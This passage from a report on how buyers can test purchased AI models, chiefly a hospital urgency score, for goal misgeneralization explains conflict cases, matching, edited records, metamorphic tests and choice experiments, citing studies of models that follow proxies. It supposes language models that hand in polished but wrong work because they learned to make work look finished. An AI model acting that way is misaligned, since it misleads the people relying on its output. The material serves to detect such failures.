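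The Department of Defense's guidebook comes closest to asking for a test that would expose a proxy, because it calls for assurance that a model decides for the right reasons. To meet that demand, a tester would have to look for cases where right and wrong reasons lead to different outputs. Stress tests do not necessarily include such cases. If the benefits office adds spelling mistakes to its letters or sends 10,000 of them in an hour, it learns whether the service still works under those conditions, but a model that follows tone may pass both tests.

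### What hospitals and cities do

Hospitals provide some of the best figures on how often buyers test. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. In the survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those hospitals had models from the supplier of their electronic records. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had evaluated them for bias on such data. Hospitals that developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system were more likely to evaluate models locally.

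About two in five hospitals with predictive models did not report checking accuracy on their own patients. This gap makes wrong goals in purchased models harder to catch, since hospitals that only buy models know less about the training than those that build them.

The 61% figure also doesn't show which cases hospitals used or how they scored the models. Kamran and colleagues found that Epic's first sepsis model scored well when they counted every prediction, but no better than guessing when they counted only predictions made before staff had acted. A hospital could truthfully report a local evaluation of accuracy whether it had calculated only the first score or both.

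An evaluation for bias may reveal a proxy by accident. Suppose staff order blood cultures later for patients who do not speak English, and the urgency score follows the orders. A comparison by language would show that the score misses more sick patients among those who do not speak English, and someone investigating the gap might discover that the score follows the orders. If staff are equally slow to notice illness in every group, the comparison will show no gap, but the model will still miss the patients whose illness staff have not noticed.

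Cities face a more basic difficulty because they often acquire AI outside the conventional procurement process. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) found this in interviews with employees of seven US cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. A formal purchase gives somebody a chance to set a requirement and a pass mark. When a department starts using a tool some other way, there may be no point at which anyone would require an acceptance test, let alone one that includes conflict cases.

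### A test built from an organisation's own work

A careful buyer can also take its test cases from work its staff have already done. For example, a research institute that wants a language model to draft its reports might give two models twenty of its past assignments and have senior researchers grade the results against the standard they expect of an employee. The models could have almost the same scores on public benchmarks, but average 80% and 65% on the institute's assignments.

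In that case the institute would have learned almost nothing from the benchmarks about which model to choose, but a good deal from its own assignments. Marking by hand is slow, but language models that mark answers tend to favour their own output, so if the institute used one of the two models as the marker, that model might score better than it should.

A test like this measures skill, and its grades don't show what goals the models have. Suppose both models usually handed in their first attempt, even when it was poor. They may have been unable to tell that it was poor, or they may have been able to tell but had learned to produce work that looked finished, because such work was usually good in training. A low grade is consistent with both explanations.

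A buyer could try to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill by using the part of Shah and colleagues' definition that concerns capability. The tester would give the model a task whose obvious first answer looks complete but contains an error that a simple check would reveal, then repeat the task with an explicit instruction to make that check. If the model still cannot find the error, it probably lacks the skill. If it finds the error easily when told to check, but gives the polished wrong answer every time it isn't told, the tester has some evidence that its goal was to make the work look finished. One such task would prove little, since the model might have misunderstood how much checking the user wanted. The tester would therefore need to vary the work and state plainly each time that a correct answer matters more than a quick one.

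## Why a model with the wrong goal can pass a representative test

A test on a hospital's own recent admissions may contain few or no conflict cases, even though a real ward has all kinds of patients. Two hypothetical versions of the urgency score illustrate what happens then. One gives a high score to every patient ill enough to need urgent treatment, and the other to every patient the staff are worried about. Real models make errors, but assuming that these two make none keeps the arithmetic simple.

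The hospital runs both models on 2,000 past admissions, including 200 ill patients. In test A, staff had noticed every ill patient and worried about nobody else. In test B, 40 patients (2%) are conflict cases.

| Patients | Number in test A | Number in test B | Illness model | Worry model |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Ill, staff worried | 200 | 180 | High (right) | High (right) |
| Well, staff not worried | 1,800 | 1,780 | Low (right) | Low (right) |
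| Ill, staff not worried | 0 | 20 | High (right) | Low (wrong) |
| Well, staff worried | 0 | 20 | Low (right) | High (wrong) |

In test A, the two models agree on every patient's score and are always right, so no scoring rule could tell them apart. In test B, the worry model is still right for 98% of patients. Its AUROC is 0.94 (counting ties as half), well above the hospital's pass mark of 0.80, even though the model gives a low score to all 20 patients the hospital bought it to find.

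The wrong model can even score higher on accuracy. If a model that follows illness makes ordinary mistakes on 4% of patients, its accuracy is 96%, which is lower than the worry model's.

### When the known cases fit two goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proves a general result of this kind about training. It compares the goal in the training signal, U, with some other goal, Ũ. A training environment is *ambiguous* between them if exactly the same ways of behaving are best for U and for Ũ under every condition available for training. Ũ *substantially diverges* from U if, under at least one condition, in training or outside it, every way of behaving that is best for Ũ does very badly on U. Illness and staff worry would meet both definitions if staff had worried about every ill patient in the vendor's records and no others, but staff on some other ward miss many ill patients.

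The paper's lemma is about a training method that might produce any agent that behaves optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between a goal U and a substantially divergent goal Ũ, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes.

The proof uses an agent that pursues Ũ with full competence everywhere. Under the training conditions, whatever is best for Ũ is also best for U, so the agent behaves optimally according to the training signal. Under the condition where the goals diverge, it still does what is best for Ũ and therefore does very badly on U. The training method might produce any agent that is optimal in training, including this one.

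The lemma shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is. Real learning algorithms favour some solutions over others, so they may be less indifferent than the lemma assumes, but they need not favour the intended solution. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) considers a learner that chooses the shortest rule that fits its data. If the task is to recognise a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and the training set has only two correct strings, the learner may memorise both, because a list of two is shorter than the general rule. In a hospital record, an antibiotic order is a single entry, whereas a model has to work out illness from hours of pulse readings, temperatures and blood results. A preference for short rules could easily lead the model to rely on the orders.

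### What carries over to a test

The lemma does not apply directly to an acceptance test, because the buyer does not train the model, but the main step of its proof does not depend on training. Wherever two goals make the same behaviour best, an agent that is perfect at one is perfect at the other. If the hospital's test conditions are ambiguous between illness and worry, a fully competent worry-following model will get full marks for detecting illness, and the hospital cannot tell from a pass which goal the model has.

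The lemma's reason for expecting such a model does not apply to the buyer's records, because it depends on the vendor's training data. The buyer's ordinary admissions may also include conflict cases that the training data lacked, for example if staff at the vendor's hospitals noticed nearly every ill patient and the buyer's staff do not. A local test could then expose the proxy even if nobody had thought of it.

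But data from a new place can have the same gaps as the old data. Developers often test question-answering models on datasets from a different source than the training data. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that these datasets contain the same types of shortcut, so a model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on a second dataset. Similarly, doctors at different hospitals commonly order a blood culture when they suspect sepsis, so a model that predicts sepsis from those orders may do well at many hospitals.

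Exact ambiguity is probably rare in real records, since a single conflict case can break it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) covers the more realistic situation in which conflict cases exist but are scarce. Its rewards are scaled so that an agent can lose at most 1 in any level of a game. If a share α of the training levels are conflict cases, an agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most α on average. Suppose training can end with any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, this includes an agent that pursues only the proxy. If conflict cases make up a larger share β in use, and the agent loses more than C in each, its average loss is more than βC.

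By the same arithmetic, a model can get every conflict case in test B wrong and still meet a requirement of 95% accuracy.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents in three maze games, varying the share of conflict levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, and then tested them on conflict levels. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games followed the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, they stopped following it at about 1%. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule for the share of conflict cases a vendor needs.

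Methods that search for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result mostly did better. In one of the two games that had needed 10%, 1% was enough with these methods. Buyers can similarly build conflict cases for their tests instead of relying on a random sample to contain them.

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do under new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of an AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. The AI has learned exactly how each treatment affects its current patients. It then has to treat patients who have taken a second drug that improved their blood pressure.

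Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs the AI might have about how the disease works. Both predict the same results for the present patients, so nobody can tell which set the AI holds by watching what it chooses for them. For the new patients, one set predicts an average outcome of 0.2 with the first treatment and 0.8 with the second, so the AI would choose the second. The other set predicts 0.8 with the first treatment and 0.4 with the second, so the AI would choose the first.

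Observation can still rule out some decisions. Bellot and colleagues derive a criterion for when at least one decision is certain to look worse to the AI than another, and an observer can check it from past behaviour. Roughly, the criterion is more likely to be met if the new condition was already common in the old data. In the blood pressure example, it rules out neither treatment. The result assumes that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people observed it, and that it chooses what it expects to work best.

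### Equal scores in practice

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues looked for this problem in the kinds of models that companies deploy. They call a training process *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data, which the developer sets aside at random from the same source as the training data. To detect underspecification, they trained a model several times, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random numbers that set its starting weights, and checked that the resulting models had nearly equal held-out scores. They then ran stress tests, which change the inputs in ways that matter in practice, to see whether the models behaved differently.

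One of their experiments closely resembles the hospital example. They used records of 703,782 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose this condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of a routine set of tests. Patients whom staff are watching more closely may have extra samples taken at other hours, often with a smaller set of tests. The time of a sample and the tests that accompany it therefore give some indication of how concerned staff are about the patient.

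D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, with five random starts for each of three network designs. Their scores on held-out data were all between 34.59 and 36.61 on a measure that rewards catching cases without raising false alarms. The researchers then shifted the time of day in the test records and removed every blood test outside a basic panel of seven. The scores fell and varied more. One model was far more sensitive to these changes than another that differed only in its random start. Many of each model's decisions about whether to raise an alarm changed, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

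Lost medical information may explain some of the fall, since kidney function varies over the day and the deleted tests also describe the patient's condition. But a model trained without any time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test. The other models had used the time of day without needing it for their scores, and a buyer who saw only those scores could not have known that they used it.

Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random start showed a similar pattern. They averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary photographs did not clearly predict which classifiers would do best on the pixelated copies.

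D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 language models to judge how similar two sentences are. All the models' ratings correlated closely with human ratings, at 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers also measured whether each model rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between this gender association and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Choosing the model that best matched human ratings would have been a poor way to avoid gender stereotypes.

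In these experiments the proxy was unnecessary. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the proxy contains information missing from the rest of the input. A doctor who marks a skin lesion with surgical ink may know something the photograph does not show, so the best possible model for such photographs has to use the ink. Similarly, a nurse may call a doctor because a patient looks grey, and the doctor orders a blood culture, but nobody records the colour of the patient's face. On a representative test, a model that uses the blood culture order can then outscore one that ignores it. A hospital that buys the model with the highest score may therefore be choosing one because it relies on the proxy.

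### Later experiments

Researchers have since run such stress tests on medical images, clinical predictions and language tasks, according to *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025). A model can also score lower on a stress test because it has lost skill, as on the pixelated photographs, so a lower score does not always reveal a wrong goal. Experiments with two clearly defined rules are easier to interpret.

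*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. "The dog is barking" becomes "Is the dog barking?" whether the rule is to move the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary verb of the main clause. "The dog that has eaten is barking" separates the rules, because moving the first auxiliary gives "Has the dog that eaten is barking?" The training sentences fitted both rules. The researchers trained 80 models from different random starts on each of several mixtures of sentences. With some mixtures, the models clustered at 0% or 100% accuracy on sentences that separated the rules. One group of smaller models instead clustered around 70%, which suggests that they did not apply either rule consistently.

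*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined 79 language models on the same task. All had perfect scores on familiar kinds of sentences, but on the separating sentences they again fell into two groups, one for each rule. This is much like test A, where the hospital had two models with perfect scores and no case that could distinguish them.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that some patients would get a different diagnosis from an equally accurate model that had started from different random numbers. A buyer could look for such cases by comparing several models and investigating the patients on whom they disagree, but this would miss models that agree for different reasons. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where models with comparable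 performance make the same decision using different features of the input. The illness model and the worry model do this for every patient in test A, so their agreement would not be reassuring. The paper looks for such differences with tools that estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision, but cautions that these estimates cannot prove that two models work differently inside.

### The case for representative testing

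Representative testing has an important advantage, which is that it measures error correctly even if nobody knows what goal the model has. Suppose the hospital draws its test patients at random from exactly the population on which it will use the model, and has the right answer for each. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\ell(f(x),y)\right]$$

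Here f is the model, x is a patient's record, y is the right answer, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output, n is the number of test patients and P is the population. The left side is the average penalty the hospital should expect in the test, and the right side is the average penalty in use. The equation holds whether f follows illness, worry or anything else. The worry model will therefore continue to be right about 98% of the time on patients like those in test B.

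A buyer can also build a representative test without listing suspected proxies. If the model relies on a proxy that nobody has thought of, the resulting errors appear in the sample about as often as they will in use. A test built from conflict cases covers only the proxies its designers suspected, and its error rate is a poor guide to how often the model will fail on the ward.

A model that follows a proxy does no harm if the proxy always matches the intended goal in use. If staff at this hospital notice every ill patient in time for the score, there are no unnoticed patients for the worry model to miss, and a buyer who rejected it over that risk would be turning down a good product.

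Good performance also often carries over to somewhat different conditions. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compared a wide range of models and datasets and found that accuracy on new kinds of data closely followed a rising linear trend with accuracy on the original kind. The models could be much less accurate on the new data, but the better ones generally remained better. If purchased models follow this pattern, choosing the one that scores highest on a representative test is a sensible way to prepare for changing conditions.

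This is good evidence for choosing a strong model over a weak one, but it is less useful when the candidates have nearly equal scores. D'Amour and colleagues' models differed only slightly on ordinary data, and those differences were mostly poor predictors of how the models would do on stress tests.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can break the trend or even reverse it, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse on new data. They add that this can also happen with shortcuts. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out that testing under one new condition does not remove the problem, because a model may do well there by accident.

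### A change on the ward

The equation applies only while the patients and how staff treat them stay as they were in the test. Suppose the hospital accepts the worry model after test B. A year later, the hospital fits every patient with sensors that automatically record pulse, breathing and temperature, and employs fewer nurses at night. The records show illness as clearly as before, but staff notice it later. Of every 200 ill patients, 80 now have no orders when the model scores them, up from 20.

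A model that follows illness would be unaffected. The worry model now misses 80 of the 200 ill patients, four times as many as before, and its AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.79, just below the pass mark. Its accuracy falls only from 98% to 95%, because nine patients in ten are well and it still gets nearly all of them right. A manager who sees only the accuracy figure might not be concerned. The hospital also needs the score more than before, because there are fewer nurses to notice the patients it misses.

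The original test correctly estimated the model's AUROC on the ward as it was then. Local validation is worth repeating because a new representative sample would reveal the fall in AUROC, but by then the model would already have missed patients.

### Rare cases with high costs

Even without any change, a representative test can lead to the wrong choice if it counts every error equally. Suppose that missing an ill patient does as much harm as 100 false alarms. On test B, the worry model misses 20 ill patients and raises 20 false alarms, which together do as much harm as 2,020 false alarms. A model that follows illness might miss no ill patients but raise 80 false alarms. Its accuracy would be 96%, compared with 98% for the worry model, but it would do about one twenty-fifth of the harm.

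The hospital can deal with this without giving up representative testing by setting the penalty ℓ at 100 for a missed patient and 1 for a false alarm. The equation still holds, but nearly all of the worry model's measured harm now comes from 20 patients, so the result depends heavily on how many such patients are in the sample. If conflict cases made up only one in 10,000 admissions, a random test of 2,000 would have about an 82% chance of containing none. The estimate would still be correct on average over many such tests, but a hospital that ran only one would most likely find no difference between the two models.

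## Tests that set the intended goal against a suspected proxy

A random sample may contain too few conflict cases, so the hospital's testers have to search old records for them or create them by altering records. Apart from the conflict, these cases should be as ordinary as possible.

### Building conflict cases for the urgency score

The testers first list the suspected proxies and work out when each could be present without illness, or absent despite it. If the suspected proxy is a blood culture order, the test needs both ill patients without an order and patients with a precautionary order who turn out not to be seriously ill. If it included only the ill patients, a model that gave everybody a high score would pass.

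The testers can use the time stamps in the hospital's records to find both groups of patients. For the unnoticed patients, they look for people who needed urgent treatment and cut off each record a few hours earlier, before staff had ordered anything. For the others, they look for patients who had a culture order but did not need urgent treatment in the next twelve hours. A panel of doctors then judges how ill each patient was. The doctors can use what happened later, but the testers should hide the orders from them. Otherwise the doctors may take an order as a sign of illness, and the test would then partly score the model against the proxy.

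Unnoticed patients are probably less obviously ill than the others, which may be why nobody noticed them. A model could miss them for the same reason, without paying any attention to orders. The testers can allow for this by matching. For every ill patient without orders, they find an ill patient with orders who has a similar age, pulse, temperature, blood pressure and breathing rate, and who has been in hospital for about as long. They match the well patients in the same way. Suppose the hospital treats a score of 60 or more as urgent and gets these invented results, with 100 patients in each group:

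| | Staff had ordered tests | Staff had ordered nothing |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ill patients the model missed | 12 | 58 |
| Well patients who set off a false alarm | 41 | 9 |

The intended goal and the suspected proxy conflict for ill patients without orders and well patients with orders. The model made 99 errors on these 200 patients, compared with 21 on the 200 ordinary patients matched with them. It missed illness in patients without orders and raised false alarms for patients with orders, as we would expect if it relied on orders. Trouble spotting faint illness would not explain so many extra false alarms.

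Matching controls only for differences that somebody recorded. The testers can avoid this problem by comparing each record with an altered copy of itself. They copy the records of the 100 ill patients with orders, delete from the copies the orders and everything that followed from them, such as test results and antibiotic doses, and run both versions through the model. Suppose the model misses 12 patients in the original records and 47 in the copies. Every pulse and temperature is the same in both, so the deletions must account for the difference.

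However, the scores might fall simply because a record with a missing order looks unlike anything in the training data, and the model reacts to the gap. Testers can check for this with a sham edit, in which they delete an equally common order that has little to do with illness, such as one for a vegetarian meal. If the scores fall just as far, the model is probably reacting to the editing.

The testers also have to decide how much change in a score to tolerate. An order can carry real information, so a model that lowers a patient's score from 90 to 80 when the order is removed may be behaving sensibly. Counting how many ill patients fall below 60 is therefore a better test than requiring every score to stay the same.

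### Tests that need no answer key

Testers can make some comparisons between a record and its copy without knowing the right score. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The tester states how the output should respond to a change in the input and checks whether it does. The urgency score should stay the same if the hospital gives the bed a new number. It should not fall if the patient's blood oxygen drops to a dangerous level and nothing else changes. The benefits office could rewrite a lawyer's letter in plain, clumsy English, have a caseworker confirm that the new version describes the same hardship, and check that its place in the queue stays the same.

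Metamorphic tests don't require a panel to judge the records, so the hospital can run them on every admission of the past year. They also don't use an answer key, which could itself contain a proxy. But a model that gives every patient a score of 50 will pass them all, since its output never changes in the wrong direction. These tests can show that a model responds to something it should ignore, but the hospital still needs cases with known answers to find out whether the model works well.

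### Matching in the hip-fracture study

An early X-ray study shows how much the choice of matching variables matters. In *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect fractures in hip X-rays from a New York hospital system. They then tested it on 207 X-rays with fractures and several sets of X-rays without fractures, each about the same size.

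| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables, including weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient variables and hospital circumstances | 0.52 |

The hospital circumstances included the scanner, the department and whether a doctor had marked the X-ray as a priority. When patients with and without fractures were matched on all of these, the model did no better than guessing. It still flagged about three-quarters of the fractures, but its false alarms rose from 49 of 209 normal X-rays to 128 of 204. The matched patients without fractures were in effect conflict cases, because people in their circumstances usually had a fracture.

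The model received only the image, so it must have picked up these circumstances from the pixels. Badgeley and colleagues trained other models on the same X-rays to show that this was possible. One identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00, and another told whether an X-ray was a priority with an AUROC of 0.79. Hospital circumstances alone predicted fractures better than the image did.

A buyer who suspected only age and sex as proxies would have matched the test cases on those, seen almost no change, and concluded that the model was relying on the bones.

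The result does not show that X-ray models generally work this way. The fracture model was simple even for its time. It reused a network trained on everyday photographs and shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels, which can erase a fine crack. Badgeley and colleagues applied the same procedure to a stronger model from Adelaide that zoomed in on the hip joint. Its AUROC was 0.99 both with and without matching, although the Adelaide records had fewer variables to match on. Still, later results for Epic's first sepsis model suggest that the problem was not limited to simple research models.

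A model that relies on such circumstances can do harm even when they make it more accurate, because the people who use its score may count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who combines the image score with the patient's details as though the two were independent. The combination had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. Similarly, a doctor who orders a culture on a hunch and then sees the urgency score rise may take the rise as confirmation, even though the order caused it.

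### Several versions of each case

One conflict case for each proxy is too few, even if the result seems clear. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that changed names, layout or other details but required the same skill.

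The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries, and the same five models averaged 85.8%. Small differences between models grew on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when all sixteen answers had to be correct.

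A fall of this kind occurs partly because small error rates compound. If a model got 3% of its answers wrong at random, it would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time (0.97^16). The best models did better than that because their errors were concentrated in particular questions. Averaged across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try.

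The errors were much less concentrated in particular families. Among the top twelve models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had just one wrong answer out of four. Failing one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the same family, which suggests that the models usually had the skill and failed because of some detail in one version.

Testing several versions of each case helps distinguish a wrong goal from an occasional slip. Suppose the hospital makes four versions of each unnoticed patient, with different ages, wards and histories but the same signs of illness and no orders. A model that scores patients by their orders should fail most or all of the versions, while one that scores them by illness but occasionally slips should fail only a scattered few. With a single version, the hospital could mistake a slip for a wrong goal, or miss a wrong goal because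 some other feature of that patient raised the score. Requiring the model to get every version right is a good test of reliability but a poor test of goals, because it also fails models that merely slip.

Some of the errors do resemble goal misgeneralization. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle although the question had changed a key detail, or it accepted a false premise. Giving the usual answer would have worked on the familiar version. The figure is approximate because another language model sorted the errors and people only spot-checked them. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed, so models fail on it more often than they do on easy questions in general.

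Anyone who writes such families should expect to discard many. After an audit, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the 251 families whose original question people could answer easily. The discarded families had ambiguous wording, wrong answers in the key, problems with the automatic marking, or variants that had changed the task.

### Choices between two objects

A tester can also give an agent a choice between two possible goals and see which it pursues. In May 2026, Jason Brown and Edward Young did this on a large scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents moved through small mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object to produce another 96, for a total of 108.

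Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never appeared in training, which made 276 possible pairs. Each agent was tested on every pair in 100 mazes.

Nothing in the training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between such objects, but they did. Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object A over object B with probability

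$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

They calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would prefer in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct 89.73% of the time on average across a larger group of nearly 300 agents, some of which had trained with a decoy object in the maze. The predictions used only the agent's other choices, so a buyer with black-box access could do the same.

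Knowing the training goal was not enough to tell which part of it an agent had learned. The agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses of any colour, while the agent trained on a red diamond went mainly for red things and showed only a weak preference for diamonds.

Earlier training also affected the agent's later preferences. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds to others, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross strongly preferred red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross.

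A buyer may not know enough about a model's training to test for these traces. Suppose the vendor of the urgency score first trained its model to predict transfers to intensive care, because it had millions of such records, and then trained it further on a few thousand charts that doctors had labelled. The documents might describe only the doctors' labels. A tester who relied on those documents would have no particular reason to suspect that the model still tended to predict transfers, just as someone who knew only about the red cross would have no reason to put a blue diamond in the maze.

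Brown and Young measured how much training history matters by predicting choices from the training alone. Their method predicted 87.7% of clear preferences correctly when it used the full history, 87.1% when it used all the stages but not their order, and 77.3% when it used only the last stage. A buyer who can get only a little information from a vendor might therefore ask for a list of everything the model was trained to predict, and worry less about the order.

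The mazes are far simpler than a hospital. Every object had two features, so Brown and Young could test every pair. They used one type of network and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent only once. Their results are stronger evidence that choice tests can work than that nine out of ten predictions would be correct for a commercial product.

### What chosen situations can reveal about a goal

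Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. The usual difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide this into two problems. The first is harmless because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, does not change what the agent does, so the observer does not need to know about it. The second arises when the situation did not force the agent to choose between two rewards that really differ, and the observer can solve it by changing the situation.

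In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square called x. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a little value on another square, y, and pass through it whenever doing so adds no steps. The first maze can't distinguish between these possibilities. In a second maze, with different walls, the agent's route shows that it places some value on y. In a third, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which gives a rough idea of how much it values y.

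Amin and Singh prove that a tester with complete control over where each action leads could find the whole reward with few experiments. The tester sets squares against each other in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, with many pairs in the same experiment. With 100 squares, about seven rounds are enough to find the one the agent values most, and a similar tournament finds the one it values least. For every other square s, the tester then offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble, which leads to the worst square with probability α and otherwise to the best. If the agent is indifferent at some α, then

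$$R(s)=\alpha R_{\min}+(1-\alpha)R_{\max}$$

The tester repeatedly halves the range of possible values for α, and can do this for all squares at once. The number of experiments therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of squares and the precision required.

No real tester has so much control, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. When the tester chose each new maze to rule out as many remaining possibilities as it could, the largest error in the estimated rewards was about 0.27 after 25 mazes. With randomly generated mazes it was 0.97 at best, and with a single maze it was more than 5. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that also chooses environments one after another, but for a human expert to act in.

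The hospital can use both ideas. If deleting a culture order lowers the scores, the model may be responding to cultures in particular or to any blood test at an odd hour. The most useful next case is one where these explanations predict different scores, such as a culture taken during the routine morning round. The testers can also copy the gamble by deleting the order, then raising the patient's pulse and breathing rate step by step until the score returns to where it was. If it takes a pulse of 140 to make up for one missing order, the model gives the order a great deal of weight.

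Amin and Singh assume that the agent pursues a fixed reward perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on this. They describe an agent by two parts, a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees only the agent's behaviour. For any reward R, some planner (a procedure that turns a reward into behaviour) would produce that behaviour, even if only by ignoring R. An agent that is perfectly good at pursuing R also behaves exactly like one that is perfectly bad at pursuing the opposite reward, −R. Testing the agent in more environments does not help, because both descriptions fit its behaviour in all of them.

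Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest description fails too. Turning a sensible description into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple, and some absurd descriptions are simpler than the sensible one. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which no amount of observation can supply. These assumptions can also mislead, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how far the common ones can be from the truth before an observer infers the wrong reward.

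If the hospital's model misses sick patients whom staff haven't noticed, it might be good at tracking how worried staff are. It might also be tracking illness, with a reasoning flaw that appears exactly when staff have placed no orders. If a model of each kind would give the same score to every possible record, no test can tell them apart.

This matters less to a buyer than it might seem. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and a hospital that knew this about its model would not need to ask about its goal. The hospital wants to know the goal because it can test the model on only some patients and has to predict how it will score the rest. Two descriptions of the goal that predict the same scores for all patients are equally useful for this. The testers can check a description such as "follows orders" against new cases,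 much as Brown and Young did with the pairs they had held back. But they still have to assume that the description holds for kinds of patient they have not tested.

### Proxies that nobody has listed

The main objection to conflict cases is that a buyer can build them only for proxies it has thought of. The hip-fracture study shows how serious this can be, since a tester who suspected only age and sex would have found nothing. No method guarantees a complete list of proxies, but several can make the list longer.

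The buyer can start by looking for possible proxies in the vendor's documents, which takes little effort. Any input that records what staff did rather than how the patient was is a possible proxy, and so is anything the model learned to predict in an earlier stage of training. If the documents name the hospitals that supplied the data, the buyer can ask how those hospitals' routines differed from its own.

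People who do the work know things no document mentions. An experienced night nurse could describe what a worrying patient's chart looks like before anyone has written down a reason: observations every half hour instead of every four hours, a move to a bed near the nurses' station, a second doctor's name. Caseworkers at the benefits office could likewise describe what letters look like when the people sending them have had help.

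The model's mistakes may point to proxies that neither source suggests. The testers can have a program search a large set of ordinary cases with known answers for groups of patients with unusually high error rates. It might find that the model misses 40% of ill patients with no blood test in the past six hours, but only 8% of the others. If each group has a 5% risk of a false alarm, a search through 500 groups will produce about 25 false alarms by chance. The testers should therefore search one half of the cases and check what they find on the other half. Even then, the search can find only proxies that already cause errors in the sample.

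A sweep through the inputs doesn't require a list of suspected proxies. The testers delete or change each field, one at a time, in every record and see which changes affect the score. With 400 fields and 2,000 records, this takes 800,000 runs, or about 13 minutes at a thousand runs a second. Testing every pair of fields would take about 44 hours. Someone still has to decide whether each influential field reflects illness or the staff's response to it. The sweep works poorly for images, because the scanner's signature is spread over the pixels, so there is no field to delete.

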